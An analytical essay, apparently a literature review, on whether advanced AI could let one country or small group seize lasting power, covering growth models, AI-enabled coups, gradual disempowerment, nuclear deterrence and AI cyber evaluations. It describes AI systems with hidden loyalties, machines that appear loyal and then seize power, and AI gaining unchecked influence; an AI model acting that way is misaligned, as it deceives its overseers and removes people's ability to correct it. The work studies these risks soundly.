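| 95% | 3.6 | 72 |

The actual gain is probably somewhere in between, since retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time. But even the largest gain in the table happens only once. After that, growth depends on how fast the remaining tasks improve.

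In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth in income per person rises from about 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only when the last weak links disappear. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year.

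The results are preliminary, and one input is especially unreliable. The researchers asked ChatGPT how many tasks firms had automated in the past. If the true rate is half of ChatGPT's figure, their estimate of how much faster machines have improved than workers falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that the researchers' growth projections are too low. Even their fastest scenario has growth of only 13 per cent by 2040, while *Weak Links* expects at least 30 per cent because it expects automation to come sooner.

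Recent history gives some support to the weak-links idea. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet American growth stayed near 2 per cent throughout. But computers replaced people in only some tasks, so this history can't show what would happen if machines replaced people in every task.

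Physical work may be the last kind of work to be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that a single essential physical task that machines can't do at any price would keep human labour necessary, even with unlimited computing power. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if AI became good enough at everything else, the rewards for automating physical work would be enormous. It also distinguishes the growth of physical industry from growth in GDP. This distinction matters for concentrated power because tasks that are hard to automate might keep GDP low even while one country built most of the world's factories and power stations.

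Weak links also make the leading country in Davidson's argument more vulnerable to an embargo. He assumed that an end to trade would cut its output to a third of its previous level. If every task is essential, a country that can't replace a crucial foreign machine could lose far more than that, however productive the rest of its economy is.

### How much depends on full automation

The accelerating growth Davidson describes requires machines that can do practically all work. Gradual progress could produce such machines, but countries would probably have years of partial automation first. Automating AI research might shorten that period, though *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that AI progress also slows if people remain essential to some of the research. Shortages of computing power or data could also slow it, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*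 (2026) points out.

Partial automation might help a country exceed half of world output, but a country starting from a quarter would need to triple its output while the rest of the world's stayed the same. The Council of Economic Advisers collected estimates of how much AI that can do only some human tasks would add to GDP, mostly over about ten years. They range from about 1 to 45 per cent. If the United States alone gained 45 per cent, its share of world output would rise from 25 to about 33 per cent. By contrast, the economist Robin Hanson estimated in 2001 that AI able to do every human task could make the economy grow by 45 per cent each year.

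The slow scenario in Jones and Tonetti's paper would change the United States' share of world output even less. If the United States grew at 2.5 per cent a year for 50 years and everyone else at 2 per cent, its share would reach only about 30 per cent.

A country could start withholding its technology at any time, but during partial automation it would lose sales without getting the explosive growth that might make up for them. If it waited until machines could do everything, its rivals would have had years to learn from its products and build their own AI. Withholding technology works best for a leader that moves from partial to full automation so quickly that rivals have little time to copy it.

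## The case that AI lets a small group rule without others' cooperation

Rulers have always needed other people, however rich or well armed their country is. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry out policies, and most of the population has to work and pay taxes. Any of these people can refuse, as many Indian soldiers did in 1857. If AI could do their work, a ruler might not need them, and could take control of a country without first outgrowing the rest of the world.

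### Why rulers came to need the public

In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Garfinkel (2023) accepts that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics very gradually, but argues that AI could also be a revolutionary technology. If it eventually replaces human labour in most domains, he thinks its closest historical comparisons are the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming. AI could take decades to replace most workers and still change who holds power far more than electricity did.

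Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, had already considered what this might do to democracy. For about 5,000 years after the first states appeared, nearly all states were dictatorships, and democracy became common only in the past 200 years. Trends of that length often reverse. Some small Greek states were close to democracies for a couple of centuries before dictatorship returned, and witch-hunting spread through Europe and died out over a similar length of time.

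Garfinkel relies partly on a theory by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that democracy spread when it did because industrialisation gave elites less to lose from it and made refusing it more dangerous. In a farming society the elite owns land, which a popular government could easily divide among the people who work it. A factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also benefit from educated workers, so they have less reason to resent paying for schools. They have more to fear from an angry public, because workers live close together in cities and serve in mass armies.

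Full automation would undo both changes. Strikes and resistance to conscription would achieve nothing if machines did the work and the fighting, and machines might also suppress protests. Most people would live on welfare while a few lived on their investments, so voters might demand far more redistribution. The elite would also no longer gain anything from educating the public. Garfinkel estimated about a four-in-five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies in 1,000 years, assuming that people and states still exist.

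That figure is a rough guess. One reader pointed out that Garfinkel had given examples of reversed trends without checking how many two-century trends survived, and Garfinkel agreed that a database of such trends would help. He also warned that theories of democratisation are hard to confirm and that this one leaves out culture. As he told another reader, the argument requires only that hiring people becomes unnecessary and more expensive than the alternative. A large collection of specialised systems could bring that about, without a sudden jump or a single very capable AI. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) takes up the same line of thought and argues that democratic decline is already visible.

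A return to dictatorship would be disastrous but not new. Kings and emperors ruled without elections but still depended on their soldiers and officials. The Praetorian Guard, whose job was to protect the Roman emperors, murdered several of them. Garfinkel's essay explains why the public might lose its influence, but AI would also have to replace the guards to make a single ruler secure.

### What stops a coup

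Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let a small group rule without others' cooperation. If AI surpassed the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, a few people or even one person might be able to seize a state, including an established democracy. The report assumes AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025.

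Between 1950 and 2010 there were more than 200 successful coups, in which soldiers or other members of the elite took power by force or the threat of it. Heads of state can also take power from within by gradually removing all the limits on their office, which political scientists call an executive coup. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson gives Venezuela as the best example. It was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, but it's hard to say on which day the coup happened.

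On military coups, Davidson follows the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that success depends mainly on what soldiers expect one another to do. Few want to fight their comrades, and all want to be on the winning side. So a government that most soldiers dislike can survive if each expects the others to defend it, and a small faction can win if the rest of the army believes it has already won.

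The new rulers then have to govern. In Ghana, discontent after one military coup grew so widespread that the officers returned power to a more democratic government. In established democracies, soldiers rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. An elected leader who wants more power has an easier start, but must still give officials and supporters a justification they can accept. All these obstacles depend on people being able to refuse to cooperate.

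### Whose orders the machines follow

Forethought describes three ways AI could remove these obstacles: loyalty to one leader, hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI. They differ greatly in how much they depend on one developer being ahead of the others.

A leader could make military AI loyal to himself without secrecy or a brilliant strategy. Davidson imagines that the United States hurries to automate its armed forces during a confrontation with China. The president insists that military AI must obey the commander-in-chief, just as drones always have. Critics point out the danger, but the president has enough support to get his way. From then on he can ignore the courts, and he no longer needs any soldier's agreement to break up a protest. This might not even be illegal at first. Davidson thinks the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit the president's control over the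 army, but its framers never imagined soldiers who could not disobey, and he isn't confident that the text forbids them.

One precaution is to build machines that refuse illegal orders, but somebody has to decide what they should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. If the machines defer to a committee, the committee could use them to stage a coup. If they interpret the law themselves, someone may find a loophole. The report recommends testing them on a huge number of difficult cases and doesn't claim to have a complete solution.

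An AI with a hidden loyalty appears to serve an army or a ministry but secretly serves somebody else, most likely a senior figure at the company that built it. Davidson thinks this would be very hard to arrange with the unreliable systems of 2025. Even with more reliable systems, a company would have to deceive its own staff, outside testers and the armed forces, and somebody might expose the loyalty years later by running a new test on an old copy of the model. Armies also use hundreds of different systems, and a general-purpose model that helped to design them might not be able to pass its loyalty on to all of them.

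A large lead would make the deception much easier. If one developer's AI is far better than everyone else's, outside auditors may lack the tools to find what the developer has hidden, and the armed forces may buy most of their systems from it. Developers that are about equally good can inspect one another's work.

Exclusive access means that a few people have much better AI than their opponents for planning, persuasion or hacking. The gap can be within a company as well as between companies. Developers already use their newest models internally for months before releasing them, and a chief executive who replaced the research staff with AI might be almost the only person with access to the best system. But when rivals are only slightly behind, the leader's opponents can get nearly the same quality of advice. Davidson also found it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access would be enough without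 loyal AI in the state's own institutions. The most obvious use of exclusive access would be to work out how to get such AI adopted.

Gradual progress with several close competitors therefore offers real protection against exclusive access and some against hidden loyalties. It offers hardly any against a leader who openly demands obedient machines. An army could use AI a year or two behind the frontier, provided the AI could do a soldier's job. The leader's advantage comes from having authority over what the state's machines do, which rivals with equally good AI lack.

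For this reason, heads of state seem better placed than companies to take this route. Davidson knew of no weapons manufacturer that had used its products to overthrow its own government. Manufacturers needed soldiers to operate the weapons, and the soldiers were loyal to the state. AI might remove that obstacle, but a company would still have to act in secret, while a president can do everything openly and call it legitimate. Davidson is particularly worried about countries such as China and Russia, whose leaders already face few limits on their power.

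### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if nobody tried to take it from them. They think states and economies serve human interests partly because people steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human work to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always held. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI did the work, people would lose most of the income that gives companies a reason to serve them.

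States depend on their citizens for taxes, and a government that wants more revenue has reason to keep them educated and productive. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. Kulveit and colleagues think a government living on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. States also recruit their police and soldiers from the population, so they risk disobedience if they mistreat it too badly. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law. If AI wrote and interpreted the laws, citizens might no longer understand them well enough to object.

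Every step could look sensible at the time. A ministry adopts AI because it is cheaper and less corrupt than its officials, and an army adopts it because foreign armies have. Politicians follow its advice because it is usually good, and elections continue but affect fewer and fewer decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions may fail to correct one another because influence can run in either direction. Voters might protect workers from the market, but companies can also use their profits to shape government policy and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers would have more money to spend this way, and governments that tried to protect human jobs would fall behind those that did not.

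This process need not concentrate power in any person. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that much of the power might pass to AI systems that neither citizens nor politicians really direct. But the process would still help someone who wanted to rule alone. AI would already have replaced most of the officials and soldiers who might have resisted, for reasons unrelated to a coup, and the would-be ruler would only have to take command of the systems that replaced them.

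Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that restrains them, so society slides towards catastrophe almost unopposed. People act on what they expect to happen, sometimes long before it does. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke mass movements and political conflict before such AI exists. Jedlička calls this kind of sudden social change a "social singularity".

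It's a good objection, although Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and explain why they expect it to fail. Conflict also doesn't reliably help the public. Forethought cites research linking upheaval with coups and the gradual erosion of democracy, and expects leaders to face less scrutiny if they introduce AI during an emergency. A popular revolt against AI might lead to strict limits on its use, or it might give a frightened government an excuse to automate its police.

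### Would slow adoption leave enough time?

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, people would have many chances to notice what was happening. They could vote, strike or go to court while the state still depended on them. A leader whose army was half automated would still need the human soldiers to obey.

Forethought agrees that armed forces will be cautious about replacing soldiers, but expects military competition to make them less cautious over time. A leader also wouldn't have to replace every soldier. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did nothing, and Davidson thinks a loyal minority of machines could be enough if the others were built to stay passive in a constitutional crisis. Venezuela also suggests that people may fail to stop a leader who concentrates power slowly. Each change may be too small to justify a confrontation,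 and the opposition may be weaker by the next change.

Time therefore helps only if people use it early. Citizens and soldiers have the most bargaining power before automation, when the danger still seems theoretical, and they lose it as machines take over their work. While they still have it, they could demand some fairly simple rules. Forethought suggests keeping the ordinary chain of command, with many junior officers each controlling a small group of machines, so that a general can't use them all without those officers' agreement. It also suggests, as a more speculative proposal, forbidding fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Both rules would require human cooperation even after the technology had made it unnecessary.

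### Several suppliers, and who sets the limits

A state can also avoid relying on one company. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems would not be enough for a coup. This protection could fail if the developers all use the same company's AI to design their weapons, because that company could corrupt all of the weapons. Using several developers also doesn't prevent open loyalty to a leader, since independent companies can all build machines that obey the president.

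A legal dispute in the United States suggests that competition between suppliers may even make it harder to restrain a government. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) traces the dispute to negotiations over a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, wanted to rule out its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that private suppliers should not dictate how it uses technology it has acquired, and that any lawful purpose must be allowed. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label governments had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and military contractors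 had to cut their commercial ties with it.

The courts have since reached different results under different rules. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she doubted that officials feared sabotage, because a few days before calling the company a risk, Hegseth had proposed legally compelling it to provide its technology. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case. According to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems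 and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

None of this is evidence that anyone was planning a coup. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, and the rulings were about how it treated a supplier, not how military AI should respond to an illegal order. But Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, also accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, so it can replace a company that insists on a limit with one that doesn't. Having several suppliers protects a state from a disloyal company, but it also makes this kind of replacement easier.

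The government may not be able to switch suppliers immediately, which would give a supplier some leverage for a while. A month after Trump's order, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a *Washington Post* report that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it to support its bombing campaign in Iran. It is hard to say whether a supplier should have any leverage, because nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that could veto military operations would itself hold a dangerous amount of power. Forethought recommends contracts that give both sides substantial bargaining power, along with oversight by legislators and courts, who can impose limits that a president can't avoid by changing suppliers.

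### Earlier tools of repression

Rulers have used new technology against their subjects before. Telegraphs let governments send troops to a rebellion sooner, machine guns let fewer soldiers hold off a larger crowd, and computers let the police keep track of more people. One could see AI as the next step in this series, in which case this route to concentrated power would not be distinctive.

But people still had to use each of these tools. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had around 90,000 full-time employees in a country of about 16 million. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities had assembled a large force of police and soldiers, but local commanders and officials decided against using it, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. With better surveillance, the government would have known more about the marchers, but that would not have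 made anyone willing to shoot them. Machines that follow orders would have taken that choice away from people, so AI seems to differ in kind from earlier tools once it can do the whole job.

Before that point, the difference is one of degree, because people still have to repair the machines, run the power stations and make the chips, and they can refuse. If some essential tasks are as hard to automate as Jones and Tonetti's model assumes, a ruler may need a small number of specialists for a long time. He could pay them far more per person than he could pay a whole population. But a few hundred people who know the regime depends on them can conspire more easily than millions of citizens, and they would be in much the same position as the Praetorian Guard. Partial automation may therefore be enough to deprive the public of its power, but a ruler would need something close to full automation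 to be safe from his own supporters.

Such a ruler would also depend completely on the machines. If they only appeared loyal, Forethought expects the coup might succeed for a time, but the AI would then seize power for itself. If they were loyal, the regime could outlast past dictatorships, many of which fell apart when the dictator died, because the machines could go on pursuing his goals indefinitely. The remaining threat would be foreign governments, which would have their own armies and no reason to obey him.

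## Whether an AI lead could give decisive military advantage

Anyone who wanted lasting power over the whole world would have to overcome foreign governments, a few of which have nuclear weapons. A country with much better AI might win most conventional wars, but to have a decisive strategic advantage, it would also need to defeat or coerce nuclear powers, which could still destroy its cities even if they lost a conventional war.

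In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued that nuclear deterrence is a key check on a state that leads in AI. They think even far better technology would not let it dominate rivals that kept their second-strike capability. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power, yet they have had little success making its government do anything it strongly opposes.

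The political scientist James Fearon agrees in his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, decided by strength and skill, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more about the outcome, and a government facing invasion probably does. So even if a country outgrew the rest of the world, as Davidson imagines, it might not dare to invade a small nuclear power.

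### The arithmetic of a first strike

An attacker could try to escape retaliation by destroying its rival's weapons, disabling the networks that carry the order to fire them, or shooting them down in flight. It would probably combine all three.

Suppose the rival has 300 warheads, and a first strike is 95 per cent effective, a figure the podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, used in summarising the interview. On average, 15 warheads survive. If missile defences then stop 90 per cent of those, one or two still reach their targets. The attacker needs both parts of the plan to work almost perfectly:

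| Warheads the strike destroys | Average number left out of 300 | Chance at least one lands, no defence | Chance at least one lands, defence stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | almost 100% | 95% |
| 95% | 15 | almost 100% | 78% |
| 99% | 3 | 95% | 26% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 26% | 3% |

These figures assume that each warhead survives independently of the others, but in reality many would survive together. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could ruin the attack. A strike might also be "95 per cent effective" in the sense that it destroys all 300 warheads 19 times out of 20 and none the other time, which still leaves an average of 15 survivors.

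Small arsenals are much easier to destroy. If a state had only 20 warheads, the same strike would leave one on average, and about 36 per cent of the time it would leave none. An AI leader might therefore be able to disarm the weakest nuclear powers long before it could disarm Russia or China. But world domination would require disarming all of them, probably at about the same time, since any left for later would have been warned. A 90 per cent chance of success against each of two rivals gives only an 81 per cent chance of success against both.

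Experts disagree about how many surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American policy has long reflected a different view, called damage limitation, on which losing two cities is much better than losing 20. If leaders think this way, a strike that would fall well short of destroying every weapon could still tempt them, and their threats to launch one would be more believable.

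### How AI could expose hidden weapons

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology was already making nuclear forces harder to hide and protect. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Their argument doesn't depend on very advanced AI, because much of it is about missile accuracy.

Accuracy matters most against silos, which have known positions but can survive anything except a very close hit. In a later paper, *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, Press estimates that if the United States had fired two warheads at each of 100 Russian silos in 1985, an average of 21 would have survived, compared with about 4 now. Attackers used to send at most two warheads to each target because the explosions could destroy any that followed. Press thinks better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem.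 With a third warhead for each silo, fewer than one in 100 would survive on average.

Greater accuracy also allows smaller explosions. If the typical miss distance halves, a warhead with one-eighth of the explosive power is just as effective against a hard target. An accurate weapon can also explode in the air, which creates little or no fallout. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks these changes could cut deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would make the strike easier to contemplate.

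But these calculations assume the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive. A missile takes almost 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and a government that detects the attack may fire its own missiles before the warheads land. Pimpale suggests that submarines could fire from much closer, giving the defender only about ten minutes.

AI would help most in finding weapons that move. China and Russia carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which they move from place to place and hide in tunnels or under netting. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. If a warhead arrives an hour after the last sighting, a truck that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. If the warhead arrives after only ten minutes, the area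 shrinks to about 310 square kilometres, which the attacker can cover with far fewer warheads. Faster analysis of the images would save some of that time, but the attacker would also need missiles that arrive quickly.

Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and the sea is full of noise. Pimpale thinks a large network of radar satellites could detect the faint wakes that moving submarines leave on the surface in some conditions. Satellites with lasers might detect a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine, since the satellites would see it only briefly.

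All of this equipment exists in some form or is physically possible, so Pimpale thinks cost is the main obstacle. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender loses any arms race. He expects AI to cut the cost of military equipment about tenfold by the mid-2030s by doing most of the engineering and administration. If interceptors cost only $100,000, the country with better AI could afford more of them than its rival could afford missiles.

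But that last figure requires a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction, already a lot to expect, would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. At the two space-launch companies whose accounts Pimpale examined, research and administration made up 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all that work for nothing, costs would still be 30 to 50 per cent of what they are now. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to make production and materials much cheaper. He expects some of those savings, partly because small production runs make components expensive, but the numbers don't yet show that an interceptor would be cheaper than a missile.

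### Why deterrence might survive

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI will make nuclear weapons easier to find. They doubt that it will make an attacker confident of finding all of them at once, because the defender will respond, and many of its responses are cheap and don't require AI as good as the attacker's. It can cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers, or drive the real ones faster. If the truck in the example above doubled its speed, the attacker would have to search four times the area. At sea, the defender can play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

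The defender also has stranger options. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that could reach a coastal city while bypassing missile defences. Fearon reports Andrew Lim's suggestion that governments could keep missile submarines in large lakes, like Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where foreign navies can't hunt them. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a state might smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory in advance. These measures would help preserve deterrence but make the world more dangerous.

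Some researchers think AI will be more useful for hiding than for searching. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist's argument that AI could be a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective. Geist also argues that combining data from large numbers of sensors may be too hard for any computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Press replies to the sceptics that learning to pick out faint patterns from noise is exactly what AI is good at.

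An attacker also can't test a first strike on its real target. The strike would have to hit every submarine, truck and silo within minutes, with no second chance. Fearon points out that the plan would involve thousands of uncertain steps, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate its chance of success. A simulation would help only if it included any tricks the rival was saving for wartime.

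This is a strong argument against being confident in a first strike, but parts of one can be tested. A navy can track foreign submarines for years in peacetime and send ships to check its predictions of where they are. It can also test interceptors against its own missiles. But it can't rehearse carrying out every part of the strike at once against an enemy that is trying to survive.

Even a successful test might not persuade a political leader. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to believe the claim and be willing to fire hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons because of it. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what nuclear war would look like, but can only guess how bad it would be if another country won the race to AGI.

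A state with an AI lead might not have to attack, because a rival that feared it could no longer retaliate might give way in a crisis. Pimpale thinks this would give the leading state enormous leverage. Press observes that even sceptics expect AI to make governments less sure that their forces would survive an attack. But the stronger state couldn't be sure that its attack would work either, and the weaker one could still threaten to retaliate over anything important enough. Coercion would probably work better in secondary disputes than when a government's survival is at stake.

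In a LawAI commentary, Goldstein and Salib conclude that winning the AI race is less attractive than it looks. If AGI doesn't disrupt nuclear deterrence, the winner won't rule the world. If it does, every country is in danger, because governments will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate. This is a good reason for a government not to want such a race, but an ambitious ruler might accept the danger.

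### Attacks on command networks

An attacker could try to stop the order to fire instead of finding every weapon. The American nuclear command network includes more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and communications stations. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten such networks, and the hardest to assess. He thinks hacking might only delay retaliation, but a delay could give the attacker time to find more submarines and launchers.

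Governments have prepared for the loss of their command systems. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the government. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system to launch a retaliatory strike automatically in similar circumstances. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, where they might survive even a direct nuclear hit.

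Tests on simulated networks give some evidence of how well AI can hack ordinary ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete the attack in April 2026. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The Decoder reported that by May a newer version had succeeded in six of ten. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the model also completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts.

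In February, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from the eight months it had estimated the previous November. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, though it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

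However, AISI's simulated networks had no defenders and lacked common security tools. The AI started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. An attack on nuclear command would be far harder, because governments isolate much of the equipment from outside networks. The intruder would also have to stay hidden until the strike, because a rival that noticed the intrusion might think a nuclear attack had begun. The tests don't measure this kind of stealth, which is probably the ability an attacker would need most.

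The test results also give little sign of a lasting lead. GPT-5.5 completed the company attack in three of ten attempts in May, as Claude Mythos Preview had in April. Epoch AI notes that some people doubted how dangerous Claude Mythos Preview was, because OpenAI had released a comparable model without causing a cyber catastrophe. Defenders can use such models too, as they used earlier tools for finding software flaws. Still, a nuclear power that stopped updating its defences for a few years could become very vulnerable.

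### What changes if progress is gradual

According to Winter-Levy, much depends on whether AI produces military advantages faster than rivals can adapt. Gradual progress should usually give rivals more time. A country can't secretly fill the oceans with sensors or put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit, and building such systems takes years. The United States doesn't plan to launch the first satellite of its new radar network until 2028. A lead of a few months would probably run out long before such a network was complete.

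Rivals don't always respond promptly to a military advantage, even when they have time to. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, so the advantage lasted for years, although the United States was never close to being able to destroy all Soviet nuclear forces. AI could create similar periods of vulnerability, and a country far enough ahead might create several at once.

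Some advantages could also build up unnoticed. If the United States developed better software for analysing the images and signals it already collects, other countries might see no change. Small monthly improvements could eventually make their mobile launchers easy to find, without any single event to warn them. This is one way gradual progress could be more dangerous than a sudden, obvious breakthrough.

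A hidden advantage is hard to use for coercion. To frighten a rival, the leader would have to reveal what it could do, and the rival could then start building decoys. The leader could instead attack without warning, but it would be relying on a strike it had never tested. A cautious rival might also assume the worst and adopt countermeasures before it had any evidence.

Those countermeasures could themselves be dangerous. Governments might build more warheads, let junior officers launch them, or plan to fire as soon as their sensors detected an attack. Each step would make retaliation more certain but also accidental war more likely. Pimpale expects such changes to begin before anyone finishes building the systems that could disarm a rival.

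### Conventional war

Most countries have no nuclear weapons of their own, and an AI leader might defeat them with conventional forces. Even a nuclear power might give up a disputed border region rather than risk nuclear war. For example, Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons, expects the largest change to come from swarms. In a 2025 interview with Rodriguez, he said that Ukraine and Russia were using tens of thousands of drones, but that people controlled most of them remotely and the drones rarely worked together. A swarm could attack from several directions at once and adjust as the enemy moved. Armies have squads, companies and battalions largely because one commander can't give orders to 10,000 soldiers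 directly, but software could coordinate 10,000 drones without those layers.

Scharre expects this shift to take decades. He thinks that in most military revolutions, finding the best way to use a technology has mattered more than having it first or having the best version. Electricity's slow spread through armed forces fits this pattern. He estimates that AI makes up only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget, so he sees militaries competing to adopt it well rather than racing to spend more. A country could therefore have the best AI laboratories and still have armed forces too badly organised to use AI well.

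In recent wars, the effect of new weapons has depended heavily on how armies used them. Fearon credits early use of drones with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. In Ukraine, drones seem to have made it harder to take territory. Soldiers said they could not gather for an assault because the enemy could see them from above, and Scharre said this had helped keep the front line static. At sea, Ukraine spent tens of millions of dollars on small drone boats and used them to sink or damage several Russian warships worth hundreds of millions.

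Cheap drones thus helped a weaker country resist a stronger one, the opposite of what someone seeking world domination would want. Fearon guesses that AI will generally favour defence once several countries have it, because attackers have to cross open ground where sensors can find them. But the evidence from Ukraine mostly concerns remotely controlled drones used by two armies that both had plenty. If only one side had good swarms, the result might look more like Nagorno-Karabakh.

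Faster weapons could also force armies to give up human control. Warships have had automatic defences against missiles since at least the 1980s, because people react too slowly. Scharre worries that the same pressure will gradually spread to whole battles. An army whose AI makes worse but faster decisions might still win, so its opponents would feel obliged to copy it. He compares the danger to the sudden crashes that trading algorithms cause in financial markets. An exchange can stop trading when prices move too sharply, but nobody can pause a war like that. Giving machines control could help a country on the battlefield while making it harder for its leaders to stop a war they didn't want.

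AI may also make it harder to know who would win a war. Governments can count tanks and ships, but they can't easily compare two swarming algorithms without a fight. A country with an AI lead might overestimate its advantage and start a war it loses. But Fearon suggests that if both sides are good at hacking, each may doubt that its weapons will work and become more reluctant to attack.

### Would rivals sabotage the leader first?

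Countries that feared losing the AI race might try to stop the leader before it could win. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predict this. As IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains, they expect great powers to see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival. Those powers would hack the rival's data centres or, if necessary, bomb them or their power supplies. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, no country could get far enough ahead to dominate the others.

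Fearon thinks the threat that would justify such attacks is unlikely to materialise. If AI can't take away a country's ability to retaliate, the country has little reason to start a war over who develops AGI first. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, replies in effect that a government might still attack if it wrongly expected to lose its deterrent. He adds that some forms of sabotage are hard to trace, so the victim might not know whom to punish. That makes sabotage more tempting, but it also makes mistaken retaliation more likely.

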